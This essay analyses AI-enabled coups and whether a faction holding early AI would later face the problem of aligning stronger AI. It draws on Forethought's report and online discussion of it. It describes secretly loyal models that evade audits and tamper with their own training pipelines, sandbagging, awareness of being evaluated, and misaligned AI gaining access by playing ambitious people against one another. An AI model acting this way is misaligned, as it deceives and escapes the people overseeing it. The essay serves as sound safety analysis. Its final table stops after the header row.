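# Seizing power with early AI, then facing stronger AI

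## What a faction would face after seizing power with early AI

Researchers who study the political risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that, for example, a president and a few officials could take complete control of the country that leads the world in AI, with little help from other people. AI systems about as able as skilled staff would obey the group, flying its drones, watching its opponents and doing the work of the civil servants who resigned. By the morning after the takeover, the group would control the ministries and the data centres, including the chips and code for training a stronger generation of AI. It would then have to decide whether to train that generation.

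A group that seizes power with early AI, here called the victor, has carried out a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked power over a country or the world. The victor may then face an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain such power for ends that no human controller chose. How likely that is depends on whether the victor builds a stronger generation of AI and whether that generation is much harder to control than the present one.

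Near-human-level AI, or early AI, is about as able as skilled people at most mental work, and people can still largely check its output. Superintelligence is AI far more able than any person or organisation at nearly all mental work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or controllers intend, including when they cannot check it. The intentions need not be good, so a robot army that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. Hard alignment means aligning systems too capable for people to judge their work or contain their mistakes.

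### Why alignment should get harder as AI improves

Developers shape a model largely by grading what it produces. People, or programs that people trust, score an answer or a finished task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works as long as the graders can tell good work from bad. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the limits of oversight as the first reason to expect trouble. He writes that overseeing systems less capable than people should not be that hard, but overseeing systems smarter than their overseers is difficult. When a victor's early AI writes code for a drone, an engineer can read the code, run it and find the fault. If a superintelligence then gives the same engineer a design for a whole air force, based on physics that nobody has studied, the engineer can score little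 beyond how convincing it looks. Training on such scores rewards convincing work whether or not it is sound.

Testing helps with some of this, because an overseer who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still put it in thousands of situations and watch what it does. But a capable system may notice signs that it is being tested, and its good behaviour in the test is then a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this to the case of Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated operation to hide his doping. Current models already notice such signs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found more awareness of evaluation in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence than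 it used to be, though it doesn't mean the newer model misbehaves when nobody is testing it.

While people are in control, a developer who catches an AI system misbehaving can switch it off and retrain it. Cold Takes also describes a "King Lear problem": an AI system may genuinely behave well while humans are in control, but its overseers cannot learn from this how it will behave once it has power over them. If it then behaves badly, it may be able to prevent retraining, leaving the overseers no second attempt. This danger depends on how much power AI holds as well as how capable it is, so a victorious faction that has given AI control of the army and the ministries faces some of this danger even with early AI.

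All of this is still a forecast. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Hubinger agrees in the same article that nobody has yet seen how present methods fare with systems smarter than people. The article also reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared. That is good news, but the evidence comes from systems whose work overseers can still mostly check. In Situational Awareness' *Superalignment*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the control of much smarter AI unsolved but solvable. He fears that if AI starts to accelerate its own development, things could go wrong before anyone has solved the problem.

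### How a small group could take power with AI

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that can do these people's jobs removes this check. The report describes three ways a small group could exploit that to seize power.

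One is a loyal AI workforce, in which the leader of an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that answer only to the leader. In the paper's military example, tension with a foreign rival is rising, and the head of state insists that new combat robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Such a leader would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

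Another route is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. It suits the head of an AI company, who has no army to command. The chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI, then orders that AI to build the disposition into the next generation of models. Each generation passes it on to the next, until one runs military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, as a proof of concept. The executive does risk discovery, however. Davidson points out on AXRP that someone might find the loyalty five years later by running a new kind of test on a stored copy of the model, whereas a president can openly demand obedient robots and call it the normal chain of command.

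The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to hack military networks, design weapons or plan a political campaign that opponents cannot match. Exclusive access also helps with the other two routes, because these people can ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the armed forces or hide a system's loyalty from auditors.

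In this account, a faction could stage a coup without anyone having solved alignment, because AI systems that merely seem loyal would be enough. Forethought's researchers think such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems take power for themselves. (Visibly misaligned AI is less of a worry here, since a would-be ruler would hesitate to use it.) Alignment affects what happens after the coup. According to Davidson, a ruler whose AI really is aligned may hold the country indefinitely, while misaligned AI eventually replaces the ruler it deceived.

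### How soon the harder problem would arrive

The president in the opening example had AI of skilled human ability. Forethought's report assumes much stronger AI, which beats top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can also run robots able to replace soldiers. The report adds that once AI can do AI research by itself, these abilities may all appear at around the same time, possibly along with others beyond them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post announcing the report, also assumes that AI must already be quite capable by the time such a coup is possible. If that is right, the gap between seizing power and facing hard alignment may be short, because the victor would take office with nearly the last generation of AI that people can check.

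Some ways of seizing power require less advanced AI. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a head of state who manages without a brilliant AI strategist because the plan, to make all the robots loyal to the head of state, is obvious. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI that schemes on its own account. A company with a million capable AI systems can work out which tests a model will face and train it to pass them, whereas a scheming model would have to work out unaided, on its first try, how to pass every test and when to act. Both points make a seizure with fairly modest AI more plausible. But equipping an army with robots takes time, and AI companies will keep improving their models meanwhile unless something holds them back. By the time a faction wins with soldiers that run on early AI, much stronger AI may well exist in a data centre.

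Late in 2026 AI still seemed short of the level that the opening example assumes, though outsiders could not tell exactly how far. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, with people still in control of the research and AI serving mainly as an assistant. That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also concluded that AI cannot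 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises it in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had described that model as far from able to substitute for the company's scientists and engineers. AI's abilities are also uneven. In a biology exercise with the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, but it was poor at judging how novel its ideas were, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

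The speed of AI progress probably matters more to the victor than AI's exact level of capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could appear. Ten days later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that AI able to overthrow governments and superintelligent AI researchers might both arrive within a year, but might not. On such a forecast, there is almost no gap between the two unless progress slows after the first arrives or someone deliberately slows it.

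### What the victor can do next

The competition a victor faces depends largely on how far its control reaches. A victor that controls one country can stop domestic competitors from training stronger models, but foreign rivals can continue and may also try to dislodge it. A victor that controls the world has no such rivals, and the remaining risk from competitors is that someone builds AI in secret.

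Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to control the world might be to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in advanced AI, and expand from there, because very rapid AI development might make one country dominant over all the others. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks a country with a big lead would probably soon be strong enough to end the international race, but concedes that the argument fails if the race is tight. Even with a big lead, that dominance would come from further progress in AI, so a faction that had seized one country may have to build the stronger systems before it is dominant enough to do without them.

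Whatever its reach, the victor has roughly three options.

- It can scale at once, training stronger systems as fast as its chips allow. This promises the quickest gains in wealth and weapons, and it means meeting hard alignment with whatever methods happen to be at hand.
- It can scale slowly, in small steps, with a long halt for testing after each. During the halts it would put its early AI to work on automated alignment research, that is, on the research needed to align the next generation. The hope is that people only ever have to align a system slightly beyond themselves, which then helps to oversee one slightly beyond it. If any link in that chain is unsound, so is everything after it.
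- It can freeze, which means keeping AI at its current level of capability, for itself and for everyone it can control. Hard alignment then never comes up while the freeze holds. To keep it up the victor has to police chips and researchers, and also algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same AI performance be reached with less computing power.

A faction that rules only one country and freezes AI development will eventually lose its lead to foreign rivals, unless it can strike a deal with them or stop them by force. Scaling slowly is safe only while the lead lasts. A faction that rules the world can choose among all three options on their merits. It may also have a great deal of time, since Forethought researchers think coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI to pursue their goals. But they have very advanced AI in mind, and it is much less clear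 whether early AI could keep a regime in place for that long.

Whether the seizure makes an AI takeover more or less likely depends on three things. The first is whether the victor must face the hard problem of aligning stronger AI, or can rule permanently with early AI. The second is whether it could stop the development of stronger AI, at home and abroad, if it would rather not build any. The third is whether it would be careful. It may have no rivals left to make it hurry, but it may also have removed the outsiders who can find a developer's safety failures or make it act on them, including rivals, regulators, independent testers, journalists, customers and victims.

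## The view that seizing power only postpones the alignment problem

On one view, a coup with early AI changes who will face hard alignment, and when, but does nothing to remove it. The case rests on four premises:

1. To seize power, a faction needs only early AI to obey it.
2. Holding or extending that power creates pressure to build stronger AI.
3. Stronger AI will obey the victor only if somebody has solved hard alignment.
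4. Nothing in the seizure solves hard alignment.

If all four are true, the victor ends up with the problem that AI companies would have faced without a coup.

The first premise requires the AI to follow orders only until the takeover is complete. AI that merely seems loyal could do this, so a president like the one Davidson describes on AXRP, who wrongly trusts his AI with a robot army, is in danger even if he never builds a stronger system. Finnveden, Davidson's co-author on the Forethought report, considers a case of this kind in which AI systems are almost certain to take control eventually but keep a ruler in office for now because a human leader is convenient in international politics. The ruler believes he is in charge. Finnveden points out that calling this a human takeover or an AI takeover makes no difference to how much danger remains.

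The pressure in the second premise comes partly from abroad. One participant in the online discussion of Forethought's report expects reckless competition between countries to continue after a coup in one of them. The coup might intensify that competition by showing other governments that AI can put one person in control of a country. Those governments would then have stronger reasons to want to win the race and to fear losing it. The dictator's own ambition adds to the pressure. Davidson thinks a dictator is more likely than a democratic United States to try to dominate the world. In a democracy, he says, companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many factions favour trade and think well of other countries. A dictator could order every company to charge extortionate prices, and foreigners would pay because they had no other source of powerful AI. They would presumably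 stop paying once a foreign company caught up, so the dictator would have to keep improving the AI.

For the third premise, Finnveden gives a reason to doubt that today's oversight methods will carry over to much stronger AI. He discusses a "sandwiching" experiment, in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, supervised a stronger, misaligned model. A victor that scaled slowly would rely on this step working again with every generation. Finnveden thinks the experiment probably worked because people and AI had complementary skills. Once AI is better than people at nearly everything, there is no reason to expect pairing them to help as much. He is more impressed that the people did better with AI than without it, since the AI must have supplied knowledge they lacked. But he suspects that this knowledge came from correct expert writing in the training data, which contain no superhuman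 writing that a model could learn from in the same way.

Finnveden also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Training is a poor remedy when people can't reliably recognise good work or have few examples to train on, and he thinks many important tasks are like that. Research on aligning superintelligence looks like one of them. A victor that set its early AI to work on this problem could unknowingly get worse research than the AI was able to produce.

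The fourth premise is hard to dispute. People staging a coup would use AI for hacking, surveillance and keeping order, where they can see the results. They wouldn't learn from this how to judge the work of a system smarter than they are. If the seizure ends the race, the victor may have time to study the problem, but someone would still have to solve it.

The argument depends most on premise 2. A critic can accept the other three and still reject the conclusion, because a victor that never builds stronger AI never has to align it. It is also the only premise that depends on the victor's choices, and the victor might resist the pressure to build stronger AI. Premise 3 could be false if alignment proves easy at every level of capability, but then AI companies would probably have managed it without a coup, so the seizure would hardly have reduced the risk of AI takeover.

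### How a seizure could make the problem worse

By the argument so far, the victor is no worse off than an AI company would have been. But in a long reply in the same online discussion, one commenter expects anyone who attempts a takeover to massively increase the risk from AI itself by training it to hide its loyalties, deploying it widely without proper safeguards, and carrying out its plans without fully understanding them.

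Concealment matters most when the plotter is a company executive, who has to train the model to reason about what auditors look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* adds that the loyalty must also be incorrigible, meaning resistant to later training, or the next round of training might remove it. The executive has then deliberately made a model that is good at deceiving its testers and hard to correct, which are the traits that would make a misaligned model dangerous.

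Unintended goals could also outlast the first model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* credits Davidson with scenarios in which secretly loyal systems pass on their loyalty by tampering with their own training pipelines. If the first model also has a goal that nobody intended, the same tampering could pass that on, and people used to letting AI build its successors would be poorly placed to notice.

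*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It also reports that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper presents these results as proofs of concept, and they fall far short of showing that a loyalty could stay hidden through several generations of models and a coup.

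Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson whether planting a loyalty in a model would make it more likely to have other hidden goals. Filan argued that an executive who gets an AI to hide its loyalty to him should worry that it is hiding something from him as well. Even if he were 95% sure of his AI, he would be running a one-in-20 risk of causing an AI takeover, and the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson thought that teaching a model to deceive outsiders would give it a dangerous skill, but he saw no reason why training it to be loyal to someone should turn it against that person. He also said the company could keep its best tests for itself, so that even after the model learned to pass the auditors' tests, the executive could still catch it with tests it had never practised on.

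Davidson admitted that he hadn't thought through whether teaching the model strategic deception would add to the risk. His reply works as long as the executive has tests that the model has never learned to beat. That is harder to guarantee if AI has replaced the company's engineers, because the systems that write the secret tests may be copies or descendants of the ones that must pass them.

Plotters also have a reason to deploy their AI quickly. A coup might fail if another company's systems controlled half the army, so the plotters need theirs in place first. When Filan raised this, Davidson called it a good point, and thought that fear of misalignment might hold some plotters back. But he already expects AI companies to deploy their systems carelessly, in which case a plot adds less to the danger. Filan suggested that a plot might mean deploying 20% more.

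However large the increase, it would be hard to reverse. Davidson doesn't expect a single general model to steer every drone and robot, but hundreds of specialised AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, with a general model designing much of it. He raises this as an obstacle for plotters, who might fail to keep so many systems loyal to them. If they succeeded, they would still have all these systems to manage after taking power. A stronger model that took over the design work would start with access to military systems that its overseers only partly understood.

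Plans that nobody has checked could do similar damage. Suppose an AI adviser tells a plotter to move the army's passwords to a new system, close a certain office and give a supplier's software access to the ministries. Each step might help the coup but also give the AI access that the plotter never meant to grant. A few experts could probably work out what an early AI's plan would do, but the plotter can't show it to them because they might report the plot. After the coup, these changes stay in place, and stronger AI systems inherit them.

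Finnveden argues that plotters have to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, since most people oppose what they are doing. An AI company with ordinary aims can have hundreds of employees read logs and try to break its models, but a conspirator who did that would have to let the employees see what the models were doing. The difficulty remains after the plotters win, because a regime that most people oppose will still hesitate to give people control over the AI that keeps it in power. The more capable the next generation of AI is, the more people the regime will need to watch the AI, and the more risk it will take by letting them.

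This shortage of trusted people is probably the most persistent of these problems, since it affects almost any illegitimate takeover. A president who openly demands loyal robots has little need to train AI to conceal things, and may even have lawyers and officers checking the plans. But as the president's aims become clearer, fewer of those people will be willing to help.

### How a misaligned AI could use ambitious people

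The long reply also argues that human power grabs give misaligned AI an opening, which it calls "divide and rule". An AI system too weak to take power by itself could offer ambitious people more power than the rules allow and gain influence as they rise. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser how to outmanoeuvre a colleague. The adviser produces a plan that works but requires giving the AI access to another ministry's files. The minister is unlikely to report this, because the report would expose what he did with the access. The colleague may well want an AI adviser of her own once she works out why she lost.

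The precedent given in the reply is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and defeated the Aztecs with the help of far more local allies, who had their own reasons to want the empire gone. Spain ended up ruling the allies as well. Division among the locals can't be the whole explanation, because the Spaniards were divided too and nobody in Mexico managed to exploit that on a similar scale. Better weapons and more experience of conquest probably mattered a good deal. By analogy, a misaligned AI would need some advantage over the people it was playing against each other. A superintelligence would have enough of an advantage, but early AI may not, since people can largely check its work.

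Courts, auditors and rules about the use of AI make such offers harder to accept, and a coup removes many of them without removing the ambition. The victor's generals and possible heirs may all want help against one another, and they can ask their AI advisers for it. A ruler who keeps all the AI under personal control can prevent this kind of bargaining, but then a misaligned system has only one person to win over. It could keep strengthening the ruler for years, as in Finnveden's example, while the ruler approved each new grant of access and each new generation of models.

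### What a coup would suggest about earlier safety work

The participant who expects foreign competition to continue also argues that some of the damage may date from before the coup. Almost nobody wants someone to seize power over the United States, and people could help prevent it by checking AI models for hidden loyalties and stopping insiders from tampering with them. If someone seizes power anyway, the country has probably failed to take these precautions, and it has probably neglected basic alignment work too, especially since the same precautions help with both dangers. An audit that looks for a loyalty to the chief executive may also find a goal that nobody planted, and security that stops an engineer from secretly altering a model can also stop a misaligned AI from doing so.

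This is an argument from evidence, and it doesn't show that the coup itself made anything worse. It tells an observer to expect bad alignment in a world where a coup has just succeeded, much as a burnt-down hotel suggests that the owners had also neglected the lifts. (Finnveden finds some evidence pointing the other way, in the fact that the AI did what the plotters asked.)

The strength of the inference depends on how the victor won. If an executive got a hidden loyalty past every auditor, the auditing was evidently poor and probably missed other faults too. A president who openly commands loyal robots has defeated the courts and the legislature, but the engineers may have done excellent work. Preventing human takeovers and preventing misaligned AI may even conflict in some cases. The long reply includes a guess that merging all advanced AI development into one central project would make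 a human takeover more likely and misaligned AI less likely. On AXRP, Davidson also names centralisation as the main point on which the two aims might conflict, though he thinks a central project designed with coups in mind could be safer than the loosely regulated companies of 2025. If a faction captured a single, well-run project, its success would be little evidence that alignment had been neglected.

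### Whether the victor could repair the damage

A victor could accept all of this and plan to fix its models after the coup. It would no longer have auditors to deceive, so it could retrain the models to remove the deception, or scrap them and build new ones. Either would require models or data free of the deception to start from, people it trusted to do the work, and accurate audits.

Retraining the existing models is probably cheaper than rebuilding them, but the models will resist retraining if the plotters did their job well. Rebuilding requires a version from before the plot, or training data that nobody has tampered with, and these may no longer exist. Davidson points out that people who plant a secret loyalty have good reason to lock the model away and delete the records of its training data, because the loyalty could be discovered later. A victor that had done this would also have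 destroyed its best means of finding where the tampering began.

The victor would have one advantage over an outside investigator, since it knows what it planted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* notes that whoever installs a secret loyalty may also get a way to detect it. This helps with the loyalty the victor ordered, as long as the victor still has the detection method and can apply it without relying on the AI workforce that planted the loyalty. The victor would get no such method for a goal the AI acquired by accident.

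Trusted staff may be even harder to find. In the corporate version of the plot, the executive began by replacing the engineers with AI. If people took part, Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy would include both the team that shapes a model's behaviour late in training and the team that tests it for misalignment. The remaining testing experts would then be accomplices, with their own reasons to hide what they did. The victor could hire new people, but they would need deep access to the models that run the army to do the job properly. The victor might well refuse to grant that access, having just shown what a few insiders can do with it.

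The most promising way to get honest audits is to check one company's models with another's. Davidson suggests having two companies train their systems separately and search each other's for secret loyalties. He would even put both in the same robot, so that an OpenAI system might control it while an Anthropic system could shut it down. If one system is secretly loyal to someone, there is little reason to think the other is loyal to the same person. A victor that has closed the rival company, or replaced the rival's models with copies of its own, has lost this check. If it captured the company intact, it has models that its plot may never have tampered with. Those models might have their own flaws or refuse to work for a dictator, but they could still provide a second opinion.

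The victor would also have to carry out the repairs while the suspect AI was keeping it in power. It couldn't switch off the whole army for a month without tempting its enemies at home and abroad. It could replace the systems in stages, perhaps one region at a time, but the old systems might not allow this if they were seriously misaligned. The victor would also first have to believe that something was wrong. Davidson's president thinks his AI is loyal, so he has no reason to start repairs, and his subordinates may be afraid to tell him otherwise.

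A president who took power openly, kept the training records and captured a second AI company intact could probably undo much of the damage. An executive who hid a loyalty in the models, deleted the records and dismissed the engineers would have little choice but to use the suspect models to inspect themselves. Even the president would have only sound early AI, and would still need to solve hard alignment before building much stronger AI.

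## The view that seizing power ends the race and gives the victor time

People who think seizing power could reduce the risk of AI takeover can accept that hard alignment would remain unsolved. They argue that the victor would face the problem without competitors, and that most of the danger comes from competition.

Suppose an AI company finds signs, a month before release, that its newest model hides things from testers. It could spend a year finding out why, but a competitor six months behind would overtake it, possibly with a model that has the same fault. So the company fixes what it can and releases the model. The competitor reasons the same way, and both take a risk that neither would have taken without a rival. A victor that controlled every large data centre could spend the year on the fault. Its new weapons and medicines would arrive a year later, but nobody would overtake it, and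 it could take ten years if one wasn't enough.

Estimates by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, suggest how much extra time could matter. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and a dictator might get the ten years without the international cooperation that Plan A assumes.

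The ten years may also matter less than how people use them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the length of a slowdown an imperfect guide to how much safer it makes the world. It puts more weight on the effort that goes into safety and on the "safety tax" developers can bear, which is roughly the extra resources needed to build AI the safer way. This partly favours the victor, since a ruler without rivals could bear a very high safety tax, though the ruler would still have to choose to do so.

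### How much risk could remain

Forethought says in a footnote to its LessWrong post on AI-enabled coups that preventing coups would be worth working on even if human takeover were only one-tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that if a human takeover ends the race, and the race causes most of the risk of AI takeover, then a human takeover might be very good news. The commenter takes "one-tenth as bad" to mean that AI takeover loses about 100% of the value of the future and human takeover loses 10%. On those figures, anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely should welcome a higher chance of human takeover, because a certain loss of 10% is better than a more than 10% chance of losing everything.

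That threshold is right only if the seizure removes the risk of AI takeover completely. Let *p* be the chance of AI takeover if nobody seizes power, and *r* the chance that remains after somebody does. If nobody seizes power, the expected loss is *p*, assuming that a future with neither kind of takeover loses nothing. If somebody does, the expected loss is

*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.1 + 0.9*r*.

Suppose *p* is 30%. If the victor removes all the remaining risk, the seizure cuts the expected loss from 30% to 10%. If the victor only postpones the problem, *r* is also 30% and the expected loss rises to 37%, because the world gets a dictator and is just as likely as before to lose everything to AI. The expected loss is unchanged when 0.1 + 0.9*r* = 0.3, or *r* is about 22%, so the victor has to remove more than a quarter of the original risk for the seizure to reduce the expected loss. If the plotters'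 concealment and hasty deployment push *r* to 40%, the expected loss is 46%.

The argument looks much better with larger numbers. If a seizure took the world from Greenblatt's Plan E to something as safe as his Plan A, the expected loss would fall from 75% to about 16%, even after counting the harm done by the dictatorship. Someone who thinks the world is heading for Plan E could take a fairly pessimistic view of the victor and still expect a gain. For someone who starts at 30%, the answer depends on whether *r* would be above or below 22%, and nobody can estimate *r* that precisely.

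The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but it may not be. The long reply in the same LessWrong discussion points out that the prospect of human takeover gives people more reason to race. Leaders may therefore cut more corners on safety long before anyone attempts a coup, so *p* could start higher in a world that tolerated coups as a way out of the race.

Working against coups can still make sense. Finnveden accepts that anyone who believes the one-tenth figure has to consider carefully how each precaution affects the risk of AI takeover, and he expects the effect to vary a lot. Alignment audits would reduce both risks, but other precautions could make AI takeover more likely.

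### Which futures a takeover would replace

Finnveden agreed with the commenter that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the coup would have ended the race inside the country. The AI would also have done as the plotters asked, which he takes as a sign that alignment is working. But he rejected the commenter's stated assumption that a human takeover is just as likely to replace an AI takeover as to replace a future with no takeover.

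He thinks most human takeovers would happen in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover, by people or by AI. Since plotters can't easily use people to control their AI, a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the AI hands the power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well, so an AI takeover was probably unlikely with or without the coup.

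So the right *p* for judging a successful coup is the risk in the places where coups succeed, which could be much lower than the average. Suppose it is 5%, which makes the expected loss without a coup 5%. The coup raises the expected loss to 10% even if the victor removes all AI risk, and to 14.5% if the risk stays at 5%, so no value of *r* makes the coup worthwhile.

This can happen even when the average risk is still 30%. Suppose alignment has gone well in 40 of 100 possible futures, and AI would take over in only two of those. In the other 60 it has gone badly, and AI would take over in 28. If somebody attempts a coup in all 100 futures, and succeeds only in the 40 where the AI is obedient, the resulting dictatorships are together as bad as four lost futures, while the coups prevent at most two AI takeovers. In the other 60 the attempts fail, and at best they leave the 28 AI takeovers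 unchanged. The total loss rises from 30 futures to at least 32, although a commenter who looked only at the average would have predicted a large gain.

The size of the correction depends on how strongly the early AI's obedience indicates that alignment has gone well in general. In the example, the coup succeeds only in futures where it has. But if early AI is fairly easy to align, it might obey the plotters in nearly all of the 100 futures, including many where later systems would have escaped control. The coup would then succeed in bad futures as well as good ones, and *p* would stay close to 30%. A victor in one of the bad futures would have a real chance to prevent an AI takeover, but would also face the hardest version of the alignment problem.

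The correction also depends on what counts as a human takeover, as Finnveden acknowledges. Suppose that 100 coups appear to succeed, but in 20 of them the AI is only keeping the ruler in place until it no longer needs a ruler. If all 100 count as human takeovers, *r* is at least 20%. If only the other 80 count, *r* may be close to zero, but the coups have also produced 20 AI takeovers. The expected loss is at least 28% under either definition. Finnveden's correction uses the narrower one, so anyone who uses his low estimate of the remaining risk has to count the 20 AI takeovers separately.

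### Whether the race would end

The participant who expects foreign competition to continue after a coup also doubts that many people would seize power to stop the race. A general who wants to be president has no particular reason to slow down AI and a good reason to keep his country ahead.

Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could soon end the international race, though this argument fails if the race is very tight. He thought the country's new rulers would probably be willing to end it, since they had just been willing to stage a coup at home.

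The victor's lead has to be long enough both to build AI that can stop its nearest rival and to do the testing and research that AI requires. Suppose the victor needs one more year of AI progress before it can stop a rival that is two years behind. It then has about a year to spare for testing and research. If the rival is only six months behind, the victor has no time to spare and would have to build the next generation at full speed, much as an AI company would have done. In both cases, the victor faces at least the beginning of hard alignment before the race is over. It gets a long period without a race only afterwards, if the new systems still obey it.

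A victor that takes the whole world has, almost by definition, ended the race. A commenter made a version of this point in reply to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* by alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024). Herd had suggested that the first person to attack with advanced AI would probably win, but also that stopping everyone else from building it would be difficult. The commenter thought these claims conflicted, because a victor who couldn't stop others from building new AI would soon lose power to one of them. A lasting victory would therefore have to include the ability to stop them. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but said using them could still be difficult and bloody.

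The view is strongest for a victor who controls the whole world or has a lead of several years, and weakest for a president who has just captured one country in a close race.

### Herd's hope for a moratorium

Herd describes one way someone might use the time well. He expects developers to build AI that follows its owners' instructions, partly because this seems easier than giving AI good values, and partly because the people running AI projects like power. If many people then get such systems, someone may tell an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks the world might survive with a handful of governments holding superintelligence, but not indefinitely.

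He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI will see this danger. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading such AI, and enforce it with their own AI and as little force as possible. They would offer to share the benefits broadly to give other governments a reason to accept the arrangement, at least on paper. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to give an AI good values, and launch a superintelligence that could act on those values without taking orders from anyone.

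The first holders in Herd's plan already have superhuman AI that obeys them, so they have solved much of what a victor with early AI would still need to solve. That victor would have to impose the moratorium with weaker tools, if it could do so at all, and then get from systems that humans can check to systems beyond human judgement. The plan would give it time for that work, but its weaker AI would be less help.

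The plan also needs unusually decent people. Herd writes in the comments that the best long-term outcome he can see requires a good person or people in charge of the obedient AI. In another post, *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he describes a similar path to survival as putting obedient AI in the hands of a "trustworthy-enough power structure". But he worries that the worst actor would move first and control the future, because more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, while someone selfish would find it easier to order an AI to build a secret army.

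Parts of the plan would suit a selfish ruler. A dictator has strong reasons to stop other people from building AI that could overthrow him and to make sure that his own AI won't. He has much less reason to share the benefits or to launch an AI that would no longer take his orders. A selfish victor might therefore still achieve a low *r*, but his motives cast more doubt on the assumption that a human takeover would lose only 10% of the future's value.

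### Whether human takeover is much less bad

That 10% is only an illustration, and Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions whether human takeover is the lesser evil. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI to be helpful, honest and kind. Developers can also watch an AI system far more closely than a society can watch a person. The people most willing to seize the world would probably be more narcissistic and ruthless than average. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which AI is less likely to be. A human ruler could also make enormous mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid, although a ruler who took AI advice might avoid them too.

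Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he presents this as a rough note and gives several points against it. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that alignment had failed, so the AI in question might be much worse than today's models. Developers may also train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with comparatively little training in kindness. A human ruler who already has everything also has less practical reason to mistreat people.

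In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Hubinger replied that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Hubinger expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another participant added that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, while a misaligned AI could have goals that leave no room for people.

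The reply was that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others, but he also needed that circle to stay in power. A ruler who could replace anyone with an AI would not need even that circle's cooperation, and might kill most of humanity. The participant who had raised extinction thought even that world would be far better than one without people, since survivors could eventually change it. I don't see how history could settle this, because every past tyrant depended on other people and eventually died.

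The calculation depends heavily on how much of the future's value human takeover would lose. If that share is *h*, the seizure breaks even when *r* = (*p* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). The table gives this value of *r*, the highest remaining risk at which a seizure would still break even.

| Risk of AI takeover without a seizure | Human takeover loses 10% | Human takeover loses 30% | Human takeover loses 50% |
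| --- | --- | --- | --- |
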